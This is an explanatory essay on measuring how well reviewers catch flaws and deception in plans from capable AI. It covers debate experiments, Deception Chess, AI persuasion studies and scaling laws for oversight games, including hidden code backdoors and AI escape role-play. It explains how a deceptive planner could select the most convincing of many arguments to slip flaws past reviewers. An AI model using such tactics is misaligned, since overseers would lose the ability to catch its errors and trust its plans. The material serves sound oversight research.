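OpenAI's early debates mostly revealed tactics rather than miss rates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) measured how often skilled deceivers succeeded. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each question was about a science fiction story, roughly 28,000 characters long, that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations.

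In a debate, one person defended the right answer and another a wrong one. In the alternative, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. After each round, judges gave each answer a probability and decided whether to stop. Their score was the logarithm of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round, so they did best by reporting what they believed.

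Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant (P = .04) and suggests that having an equally informed opponent helps, but consultancies are closer to an ordinary plan review, where nobody is assigned to argue against the plan.

Dishonest advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time. About half of the advisers were dishonest, so the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges rejected roughly 12% of honest advisers' answers. About 31% of the answers they accepted from a single adviser would then have been wrong, compared with about half of all the answers they heard. The judges were intelligent people who knew the adviser might be lying and had practised lying in the same game themselves.

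In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge couldn't get the adviser to reveal the crucial evidence. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to make good use of evidence in the story. Greater skill might therefore make consultancies more dangerous and debates safer. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that those in their study may have missed winning strategies. Judges also contributed to the mistakes, for instance by ending a quarter of the mistaken debates after only one round.

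The experiment reproduces a gap in knowledge between a planner and its reviewers, because the debaters knew something the judges didn't. But the same people played both roles, so it doesn't reproduce a gap in reasoning ability. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers often use hidden stories because other repeatable tests of this kind are hard to devise. The judges could also rely on genuine quotations, which a planner can provide for a supplier's current price but not for next year's price.

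Other experiments suggest how much these conditions matter. Earlier studies by Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debates of only one or two turns, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants in the 2026 study judged unfamiliar claims about science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% when a single AI adviser defended one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

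An opponent helped in both studies, as in Michael's, but 57.6% is far below Michael's 84%. Carro's participants started with beliefs that were often wrong, and the debaters wrote at most 100 words per turn without quoting from a hidden text. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Reviewers of a plan would also have prior beliefs and few certified facts, so 84% looks optimistic for them.

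### Two chess games with lying advisers

*Deception Chess* (2023) describes a small experiment by members of an online forum in which the deceivers are more skilled than the person they try to deceive. A weak player faces a computer opponent and gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly want the player to lose. Chess suits this experiment because players are fairly easy to rank and the result is known within hours.

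Chess organisations usually rank players with the Elo system. If one player's rating is *d* points below another's, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player who is 400 points behind has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%. At 700 points, it is about 2%.

In the first game, the player, Alex, had a rating of roughly 800 to 900, and his advisers were rated about 1,500 to 1,600. The organiser estimated the computer's rating at 1,200 to 1,300. Alex alone would have had an expected score of about 9% against the computer and 2% against one of his advisers. He knew that some of the advisers were lying. Everyone discussed the moves in the same online chat, and he had about three hours for the whole game.

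Alex won. He judged each move on its merits, avoided risky positions and took agreement among all three advisers as a good sign. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones himself, which gives some support to the hope that people can review plans they couldn't have made. But when asked which adviser was honest, he gave a 70% probability to one of the liars.

This liar had given mostly good advice to win Alex's trust, intending to betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. A planner could gain trust in the same way if its first few plans worked well. The liar also helped Alex by mistake. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move. The liar thought it was the best move and talked Alex out of it by inventing a danger that the queen would be trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was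 real. The lie had probably saved Alex from a serious blunder, and it made him trust the liar more.

Alex also rejected good advice because it looked like a trap. The honest adviser later suggested giving up material to reach a simple, winning position, but everyone else found this suspicious and Alex refused. He won anyway, but in a closer game the refusal could have made him lose.

The second game went the other way. The player was new to chess, confused some of the notation and made at least one move by mistake. His advisers had ratings of about 1,900 on a chess website. With time running out, a liar urged him to capture a rook, while the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. He took the rook and soon lost. Afterwards, he was sure that the adviser who had urged the capture was a liar. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but when the organiser told him, he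 correctly identified the other with 90% confidence.

One player won after trusting a liar, and the other lost despite identifying the liars, so judging whether a planner is honest is evidently a different task from judging whether its plan is good. Reviewers mainly have to judge the plan, and in both games the players had to act before they knew who was honest.

The wider gap also seems to have hurt the honest adviser. The second player couldn't follow more than a move or two ahead, so all three advisers had to argue from general principles. This made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions, since the right move often depends on details that the principles leave out. An expert reviewing a superhuman plan might likewise hear two reasonable-sounding principles that support opposite choices.

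The organiser got through only two games. Even if they had been identical, one win would rule out only win rates below about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, and one loss would rule out only rates above about 95%. The players also differed in experience, and time pressure badly affected the second game.

Another limit of the experiment is that it can match a gap in Elo ratings without matching the deceiver's skill. The Elo formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, so a player at 850 has the same expected score against one at 1,550 as a player at 2,100 has against one at 2,800. But an adviser at 1,550 misreads many positions, as the liar did with the queen, and an adviser at 2,800 would misread far fewer. A harder test could replace the human advisers with chess programs.

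### What a success or a failure shows

Human deceivers do have some advantages as stand-ins, because they know from experience what people overlook and intend to exploit it. A far more capable planner that was not trying to deceive might leave flaws that were easier to see. The liar whom Alex trusted suggested that people may be specialised at deception, and that AI systems might become superhuman at it only after they have surpassed people at most other things.

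Evidence from around that time made this look plausible. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers in Michael's experiment, judges accepted its wrong answers 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human liars. But they also rejected 26% of its correct answers, so GPT-4 was an unconvincing adviser in general. Michael and colleagues suggest that its training to be honest and helpful may have made it a poor liar.

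More recent results cast doubt on whether people will keep this advantage for long. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people answer two-option quiz questions while a partner tried to steer them towards one option. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The researchers paid quiz takers for right answers and human persuaders for getting their assigned answer chosen. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a person did.

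Some participants would have chosen the wrong answer without any persuasion, but the comparison between Claude and the human persuaders is fair because the researchers assigned partners at random. Claude also did slightly better when it argued for the right answer, so part of its lead came from making people readier to agree with anything. Its influence faded over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. These persuaders were ordinary online participants, but AI also beat the elite debaters recruited by Hackenburg and colleagues, though only at changing opinions. Skilled human liars may still deceive better than some models, but they no longer look like a safe upper limit on what even 2024 systems can do.

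People are also slow and few. A debater writes one argument and moves on, but a planner could write many and submit the most convincing. If each argument had an independent 40% chance of fooling a reviewer, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of five would work, and a planner that could perfectly predict the reviewer would submit that one. No planner could predict reviewers perfectly, but even a modest ability to do so would raise the miss rate above what a single human attempt suggests.

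The success rate of human deceivers is a lower bound on that of a more capable planner that intends to deceive. If debate students can get 40% of their wrong answers past a certain kind of reviewer under certain rules, the planner could do at least as well by copying them. This bound applies only to similar reviewers and similar material. Experts who could read the whole story would have caught nearly all of those lies. The bound also doesn't apply to a planner that makes only honest mistakes, because reviewers could miss a smaller share of those.

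Failure by human deceivers is much less reassuring. If reviewers caught all 30 flaws that a group of people tried to get past them, the group's true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, and a better deceiver's rate could be anything. Describing the 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues wrote that they might well remain unsure about superhuman debaters even if their rules withstood the most devious debaters they could find. They were then hopeful about questioning earlier copies of a debater, but were already struggling with arguments too large for either side to understand. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had repaired several more weaknesses but still had no answer to those arguments.

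The finding about obfuscated arguments probably carries over best to a superhuman planner, because these arguments don't depend on how clever the deceiver is. People with no special advantage over their opponents could construct them. A planner wouldn't need to be dishonest to produce one, since it could believe in a thousand-step plan without knowing which step was wrong.

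## How can detection be scored before a plan has been carried out?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which items were flawed before anyone reviewed them. But someone who approves a plan to develop a drug may have to wait ten years to learn whether it was any good. Even then the answer may be unclear, since luck can make a sound plan fail or a flawed one succeed. So reviewers of such plans can't be scored against a ground truth. Several methods avoid the wait, but all of them miss some errors.

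### The same ideas before and after someone tried them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much experts' opinions of a proposal change once someone has carried it out. The proposals were research ideas from an earlier study about new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote some of them, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. Expert reviewers had already scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

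Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, within topics the researcher had chosen. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects and wrote short papers about the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Then 58 experts scored the finished projects, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

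| Average score | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall and the experts' ideas lost 0.63. The AI ideas also fell significantly further on all four measures. Reviewers may be stricter about a finished paper than about a proposal, but that should lower both groups' scores. The AI ideas went from ahead to behind on every measure, though the final differences were not significant when each idea counted once.

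The first overall score also barely predicted the second, with a correlation of −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the experts' ideas. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 from experts, both figures are compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3. Disagreement among reviewers would also hide part of any real relationship. If only half the variation in each set of scores reflected real differences in quality, a correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3.

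Reviewers' comments help to explain the change. Before the experiments, many had assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Afterwards, nearly all considered the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that they had mostly overlooked. A careful reader could have found some of the problems in advance. One AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and six proposed human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. The AI ideas still fell significantly further without those six. Reviewers of a factory plan could likewise check that a supplier exists, but they would mostly have to assume that it will deliver on time.

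*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compares 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of the version researchers had carried out and a rewrite. A judge given only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. Nobody tested the rewrites, so some of those preferences may have been correct.

The final scores in Si's study are opinions too, so they can't be turned into a miss rate. The projects were also small, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. But the study has an advantage over real approvals because the researchers carried out ideas regardless of how well reviewers had scored them, whereas an organisation normally carries out only the plans it approves. Suppose reviewers approve 800 of 1,000 plans, and 40 of the 800 turn out to be flawed. If 10 of the 200 rejected plans were flawed, the reviewers caught 20% of all flawed plans, but if 160 were, they caught 80%.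 The organisation couldn't tell which had happened unless it also carried out some of the rejected plans.

### Flaws that someone has marked

Researchers can score detection before a plan is carried out by planting a flaw in it, but they have to know that the flaw makes the plan worse. That may be difficult if they couldn't have made the plan themselves. A planted change, such as swapping one supplier for another, might be harmless, and the original plan might already contain a more serious error. If a reviewer found that error and rejected the original, the researchers would count the rejection as a false alarm.

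Experts can instead mark flaws in existing work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets made this way, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Each contains long answers that experts have labelled as correct or flawed, and most of the flawed ones come with a note of where the error is or what it is. The medical errors arose naturally in AI models' answers, while experts or models deliberately wrote some of the errors in other datasets.

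These notes let researchers check whether a reviewer rejected an answer for the right reason. One clinician's description of the error matched the experts' in only 34% of the flawed medical answers, compared with 80% for the best AI model. The clinician also did poorly at separating correct answers from flawed ones, with an F1 score of 0.55. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that were accepted. Accepting every answer would have scored about 0.44.

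It's unclear how many of these failures were really the clinician's, because an answer may contain several problems and two doctors may describe the same one differently. FindTheFlaws acknowledges that several clinicians working together might have done better. Agreement was even lower for arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. Human experts' explanations of the flaws in these arguments matched the official ones 26% of the time, and the best model's matched 40%.

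If the planner can revise a rejected plan, it matters whether reviewers found the real flaw. If they reject 60% of flawed plans but identify the real flaw in only half of those, the planner may fix something harmless in the other half and resubmit those plans with the original flaw. A detection rate of 60% would then overstate how much protection the reviewers provided.

As in sandwiching, expert notes omit any flaw the experts couldn't see. Recchia and colleagues add that the mix of errors in their datasets may differ from the mix a deceptive model would produce.

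### Contradictions as evidence

You can sometimes show that a system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. They look for questions *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ whose true answers must satisfy some relation *Q*, whatever those answers are. If the system's answers violate *Q*, at least one of them must be wrong.

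Fluri and colleagues checked for inconsistent evaluations in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board around doesn't change who should win, so its evaluation shouldn't change either. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared the program's evaluations of each one in different orientations, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

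Researchers checked whether a chess program's evaluation of a position stayed consistent after they played the move it recommended. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, it gave Black no chance, because White could now checkmate. An amateur who couldn't have judged the original position could still see that the two evaluations were inconsistent. This is unusually direct evidence that people can expose the mistakes of a system that plays much better than they do.

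The mistakes were rare, however, and their number fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6 when the program examined eight times as many positions before each evaluation. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more of the larger ones than random sampling did, so reviewers of a very capable planner might need a similar search to find any.

Passing such checks doesn't show that a plan is good, since a planner that always overestimates demand by 30% could be perfectly consistent. Training a planner to pass particular checks also might not make it more consistent in general. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but large contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

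Contradictions between plans can help to score reviewers even when nobody knows which plan is right. Suppose a planner answers two differently worded requests for the same factory with plans whose cost estimates can't both be right. If different reviewers see the two plans in each of 100 such pairs, and accept both plans in 40 pairs, they have missed at least 40 flawed plans. If exactly one plan in each pair is flawed, the miss rate is at least 40%. If both can be flawed, the miss rate could be as low as 25%, because reviewers might have caught 120 flawed plans in the other 60 pairs. The range of possible miss rates is therefore wide.

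### Simulations and forecasts

A plan could be simulated thousands of times before anyone carries it out, which would help to separate its merit from luck. If a plan succeeds in 92% of the simulated runs and then fails in reality, bad luck is a plausible explanation. Simulation works well for chess, where a program can follow the rules exactly, but a simulated factory depends on its designers' assumptions about suppliers, workers and demand. If the simulation and the planner share a mistaken demand forecast, the plan will keep succeeding in the simulation, and a reviewer who rejects it will appear to have raised a false alarm. Developers who train the planner in the simulator could make this worse by rewarding plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

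Another approach is to have reviewers state the probability that a plan will fail, and to score them when the results come in. A common measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the plan fails and 0 if it succeeds. Lower scores are better. Like the scoring in Michael's debates, it rewards reviewers for stating what they believe.

Luck affects each result so much that it takes many finished plans to tell a better reviewer from a worse one. Suppose 10% of plans fail, and one reviewer gives every plan a 10% chance of failure. Her average score will be about 0.090. A colleague can tell which half of the plans have a 2% risk and which half have an 18% risk. That would be very useful to know, but his average score will be only slightly better, at about 0.084. The expected difference would be about twice its standard error only after roughly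 200 finished plans, and few organisations complete that many large projects, such as factories.

Scoring forecasts about earlier stages, such as the cost of the foundations, would produce results sooner but reveal less about flaws that appear only once the factory is running. Forecasts can also change the outcome, as Fluri and colleagues point out, since people may not follow a recommendation once they have been warned about it. If a reviewer predicts that a supplier will fail and the company finds another, the company may never know whether she was right.

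### Judges who have already worked on the problem

Researchers know what they found before they publish it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished research papers to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional computing power for experiments to produce papers good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference where the human researchers had submitted theirs. For each paper, one of the original researchers, or two in one case, helped review the agent's version. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and these researchers had already worked on the same question for months.

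Both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One question asked for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tried several signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap".

It isn't clear how much the reviewers' inside knowledge contributed. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers raised many of the same objections, although it mixed serious ones with minor complaints. It never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, testing whether it can recognise bad research would require some good papers too.

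Kirgis and colleagues list as limitations that the sample was small, that there was no objective right answer, and that the human reviewers knew AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The method also requires people to have done the work first. A company could compare a planner's proposal with its private records of a finished factory, but it would know only how its own plan had turned out. If the planner proposed something better that no expert would have thought of, the comparison might count against the proposal.

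Ordinary peer review avoids some of these biases but is a poor way to establish which papers are sound. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Each committee must therefore have accepted about a quarter of the papers. If one committee's decisions were treated as correct, the other would seem to have rejected half the sound papers and accepted one in six of the flawed ones, even though neither committee was necessarily better.

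### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys can be unreliable even for questions with definite answers. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems, to address errors in 42% of the problems. Experts marked only 222 of the 319 medical items in FindTheFlaws as unambiguous and ready to use.

A few wrong labels can make good reviewers look worse and poor ones look better. Suppose experts label 100 of 1,000 plans as flawed and 900 as sound, but 45 of the 900 contain flaws the experts missed. A perfect reviewer would reject all 145 flawed plans. Scored against the experts' labels, she would have a detection rate of 100% but also 45 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

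Another reviewer catches 60 of the 100 known flaws and none of the 45 hidden ones. His false alarm rate is zero and his measured detection rate is 60%, but he has caught only 41% of all the flawed plans. An organisation that cared a lot about false alarms might choose him over the perfect reviewer. If it used the same key to train an AI critic, it would penalise the critic for noticing any flaw the experts had missed.

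Researchers can reduce this problem by having new experts recheck every plan that a reviewer rejected but that is marked as sound in the answer key. That would correct the perfect reviewer's score if the new experts could follow her objections. It wouldn't correct the other reviewer's score, since he accepted all 45 plans with hidden flaws and nobody would recheck them. Rechecking a random sample of accepted plans too would help, but only with flaws that the new experts could recognise. For the few plans that rest on a formal argument, a proof checker could verify the steps.

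### When a sound plan is unlucky

People tend to judge a decision too harshly when it turns out badly, so waiting for the results would not solve all these problems. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that kept him from working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

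The students rated the quality of this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The physician knew the same things in both versions. Across the seven pairs of cases in the experiment, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success.

Each student had seen both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the experiment may have understated the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people who each read only one version. The standardised difference between success and failure was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1, depending on the comparison. It was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome shouldn't count.

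Scoring by outcome can mislead even if nobody is biased. Suppose an organisation carries out 1,000 plans, 100 of them flawed. Half the flawed plans fail, and so do 8% of the sound ones, through bad luck, so 122 plans fail, 50 flawed and 72 sound. If the organisation labels every failed plan as flawed, a reviewer who had correctly identified all 100 flawed plans would seem to have caught only 50 of 122, or 41%, and to have raised 50 false alarms over the flawed plans that happened to succeed. Her detection rate would look no better than those of the ordinary programmers and video raters in the experiments on AI work.

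Outcomes are still useful evidence when the person who made a decision knew things the person judging it doesn't. Baron and Hershey consider them especially useful when decision-makers have a reason to deceive their evaluators. Both conditions could apply to a superhuman planner, so an organisation should trust it less after a failure, even if its explanation sounds convincing. Scoring the reviewer is different, because the organisation can examine the plan and evidence she had. A failure counts against her if it reveals a flaw she could have found, but not if it was one of the 8% that happen to sound plans. Telling the two apart may require someone who understands the plan better than she did.

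## Can detection rates be projected across generations of models?

A detection rate describes how well certain people caught the mistakes of certain models. Developers will have replaced those models many times by the time anyone has a superhuman planner. To forecast how many of its flaws reviewers would catch, researchers would need to measure how the rate changes over successive models. They have done something like this with AI overseers, but hardly at all with people.

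### Stronger advisers and stronger debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories the judges could not read, as Michael and colleagues had, but used AI models as the debaters and advisers. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write several versions of each argument and had another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge.

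As single advisers became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy fell. Each adviser defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and picking the best version of an argument helped more when the answer was wrong. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve on wrong ones. In debates, accuracy rose instead, because more persuasive models gained more when they defended the right answer. A planner's flaws might therefore become harder to catch with each generation if it argues unopposed, but easier to catch if it faces an equally strong opponent.

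However, the judge in these comparisons was an AI model, GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help, but these figures come from models at one level of persuasiveness, so they don't show a trend. The debaters could also prove that their quotations were genuine, and the AI judge did worse when they couldn't.

Combining separate studies doesn't produce a trend either. Michael's judges rarely accepted GPT-4's wrong answers, whereas Khan's judges struggled when their adviser was wrong. Advisers may have become more persuasive between the two studies. But Khan's group also selected the most convincing arguments, limited their length and screened the judges differently, and any of these changes could explain the difference.

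### Which mistakes disappear first

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included sums, anagrams, and questions about geography and science, and the researchers estimated how hard people would find each one. Newer and larger models generally got more answers right, but GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on the medium and hard tasks, with no clear gain on most of the easy ones. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still get 3,913 + 92 wrong. The later models also declined to answer less often and gave more plausible wrong answers, which can mislead a reviewer in a way that a refusal can't.

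The researchers then asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The only questions on which people missed few errors were easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. On harder questions the models made more errors, but people didn't reject more answers. The published results group the missed errors by difficulty, not by model, so they can't show whether GPT-4's errors were harder to catch than those of earlier models.

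Zhou's results count against the expectation that better systems will stop making obvious mistakes first. The order in which errors disappear matters because it changes the overall detection rate. Suppose a model makes 40 errors that reviewers catch 70% of the time and 60 that they catch 30% of the time. Reviewers would catch 46% of the errors overall, but that rate would fall to 30% if a later model stopped making only the first kind.

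| | Easily caught errors | Other errors | Detection rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 40 | 60 | 46% | 54 |
| Successor makes half as many easily caught errors | 20 | 60 | 40% | 48 |
| Successor makes half as many of the others | 40 | 30 | 53% | 33 |

The reviewers are equally good in all three rows, but the detection rate can rise or fall. The number of missed errors falls in both cases.

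A task that is hard to do can be easy to check, as the anagrams show, so we can't tell from Zhou's difficulty scale whether the detection rate will rise or fall. The type of error may be a better predictor. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and AI checkers find it harder to notice a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented fact. If new models stopped contradicting themselves but still left out premises, reviewers would catch a smaller share of their errors.

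### Why the missing series is hard to replace

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people do the same error-detection task with several generations of models. Recent studies tend to measure reliance on a single AI system. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61% of participants who received one kind of AI help adopted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters were about as accurate on items the AI got wrong with one form of help from an AI fact-checker (64.0%) as without help (61.5%). Both results cover only items on which the AI was unsure. A better model would be unsure about different items, probably harder ones, so repeating either study with a new model would change the questions too.

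*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) has a more useful design, although its detectors were AI models looking for AI-written text, not people looking for errors. It tested three generations of detector on text from different generations of models. The oldest detectors labelled most AI text as human. The next generation missed about 40–48% of AI text and wrongly flagged 36.5% of human text. The newest did much better overall but still missed 13.4% of the text from the newest models, which was harder to detect than text from older models.

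AI text was becoming harder to spot, but the detectors were improving faster. If the researchers had paired each detector only with text from its own generation, they would have seen the miss rate fall and might have concluded that AI text was becoming easier to spot. A series of studies on human reviewers could mislead in the same way if the reviewers got better tools with every new model.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

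In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with capability. They treated oversight as a game in which one AI model tries to get past another. Every model played both roles against the others, and its results gave it one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers.

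They expect skill at any game to rise with general ability between two plateaus. Below some level *g*₁, a player can't play the game at all, like a toddler at chess. Above a higher level *g*₂, more ability doesn't help, because a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't improve. With general ability *g*, skill *E* is

*E* = *E*₁ when *g* ≤ *g*₁,

*E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂, and

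*E* = *E*₂ when *g* ≥ *g*₂.

The slope α is how much skill at the game rises with each extra point of general ability. Engels and colleagues found roughly this shape in a simple counting game, then studied four games that were more like oversight.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
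| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

A 400-point Elo gap means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The success rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, though it is much higher than the rates for the other games.

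Even these figures are optimistic in one respect, because they assume a chain of oversight with the best possible number of steps, rather than a weak model directly overseeing a much stronger one. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so small chances of failure add up over a long chain.

In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were better hidden. A detection rate should count only working backdoors, and a rate calculated that way would show no sign that stronger models' backdoors were harder to catch.

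The slopes also bear on whether novices can stand in for experts, which requires success to depend only on the capability gap. Let an overseer with general ability *g* face a system that is Δ points ahead. Between the plateaus, the overseer's lead in a particular game is

*c* + (*m*ᴳ − *m*ᴴ)*g* − *m*ᴴΔ,

where *m*ᴳ is the overseers' slope, *m*ᴴ is their opponents' slope and *c* is a constant for the game. Only when the slopes are equal does *g* drop out, leaving the gap alone to decide the result. If the overseers' slope were 0.5 and the opponents' slope 1, an evenly matched pair who both gained 400 points would no longer be evenly matched. The gap would be the same, but the overseer's chance of success would fall from 50% to 24%.

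The results also may not carry over to people, because overseers in these games improve as developers release better models, and human reviewers don't. In the formula, a human reviewer's *g* would stay roughly constant while Δ grew, so the lead would shrink at a rate set by the opponents' slope. In debate that slope was about zero, which is encouraging for human judges, but in Backdoor Code it was steep. Nobody has measured the slope for reviewing plans, or worked out where human reviewers would fall on any of these curves.

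### How many reviews a trend would take

Small studies can't reveal anything but a very large change. If people review 36 flawed items and catch about 40%, the margin of error at the 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 36) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 56%.

Researchers would need about 390 reviews of flawed items for each generation to have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 40% at the 5% significance level. Finding a five-point fall would take nearly 1,600. Dissanayake's experiment had 71 usable reviews of silent defects, and Grunde-McLaughlin's final test had 24 reviews of wrong answers with each display.

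Even 390 reviews are too few if the same people or flaws appear repeatedly, because those reviews aren't independent. Detection rates in Dissanayake's experiment varied so widely between tasks that the choice of flaws could easily hide a trend. If the true rate varied from flaw to flaw with a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 63 different flaws per generation to detect a ten-point fall, even with an unlimited number of reviewers. They could remove this variation by reusing the same flaws, but then they would learn only whether reviewers had changed, not whether new models' mistakes were harder to catch.

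Forecasting magnifies these errors. Suppose researchers measure five generations with 390 reviews each and find detection rates near 40%, each with a margin of error of about five percentage points. If they extend a straight line through the results to the tenth generation, the margin grows to about 11 points. With 36 reviews per generation, it would be about 36 points, which would make the forecast almost useless. Both calculations assume that the true trend is a straight line.

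### Three curves through the same points

The choice of curve can matter even more than the sample size. If reviewers caught 62%, 54%, 49%, 44% and 41% of the flaws made by five successive generations, a straight line, an S-curve that slowly approaches zero and a curve that levels off at 35% would each come within two points of every measurement.

| Curve | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 15 |
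|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40% | 14% | Below zero |
| S-curve | 40% | 19% | 7% |
| Plateau | 41% | 36% | 35% |

By the fifteenth generation, reviewers would catch about a third of the flaws if detection follows the plateau and about a fourteenth if it follows the S-curve. The straight line gives an impossible rate, but that doesn't help to choose between the other two. A sample of 390 reviews per generation is too small to distinguish any of the three curves. About 9,600 per generation would reduce the margin of error to one percentage point, enough to distinguish the plateau from the others. The line and the S-curve would still be indistinguishable, because they differ by no more than about a tenth of a point over the first five generations.

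Engels and colleagues faced the same choice between a straight line and a plateau, and decided it for each game with a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. They could only use it to compare the models they tested. Their estimates for wider gaps assume that neither side's skill levels off. Oversight would be easier than they predict if attackers' skill levelled off, and harder if overseers' skill did.

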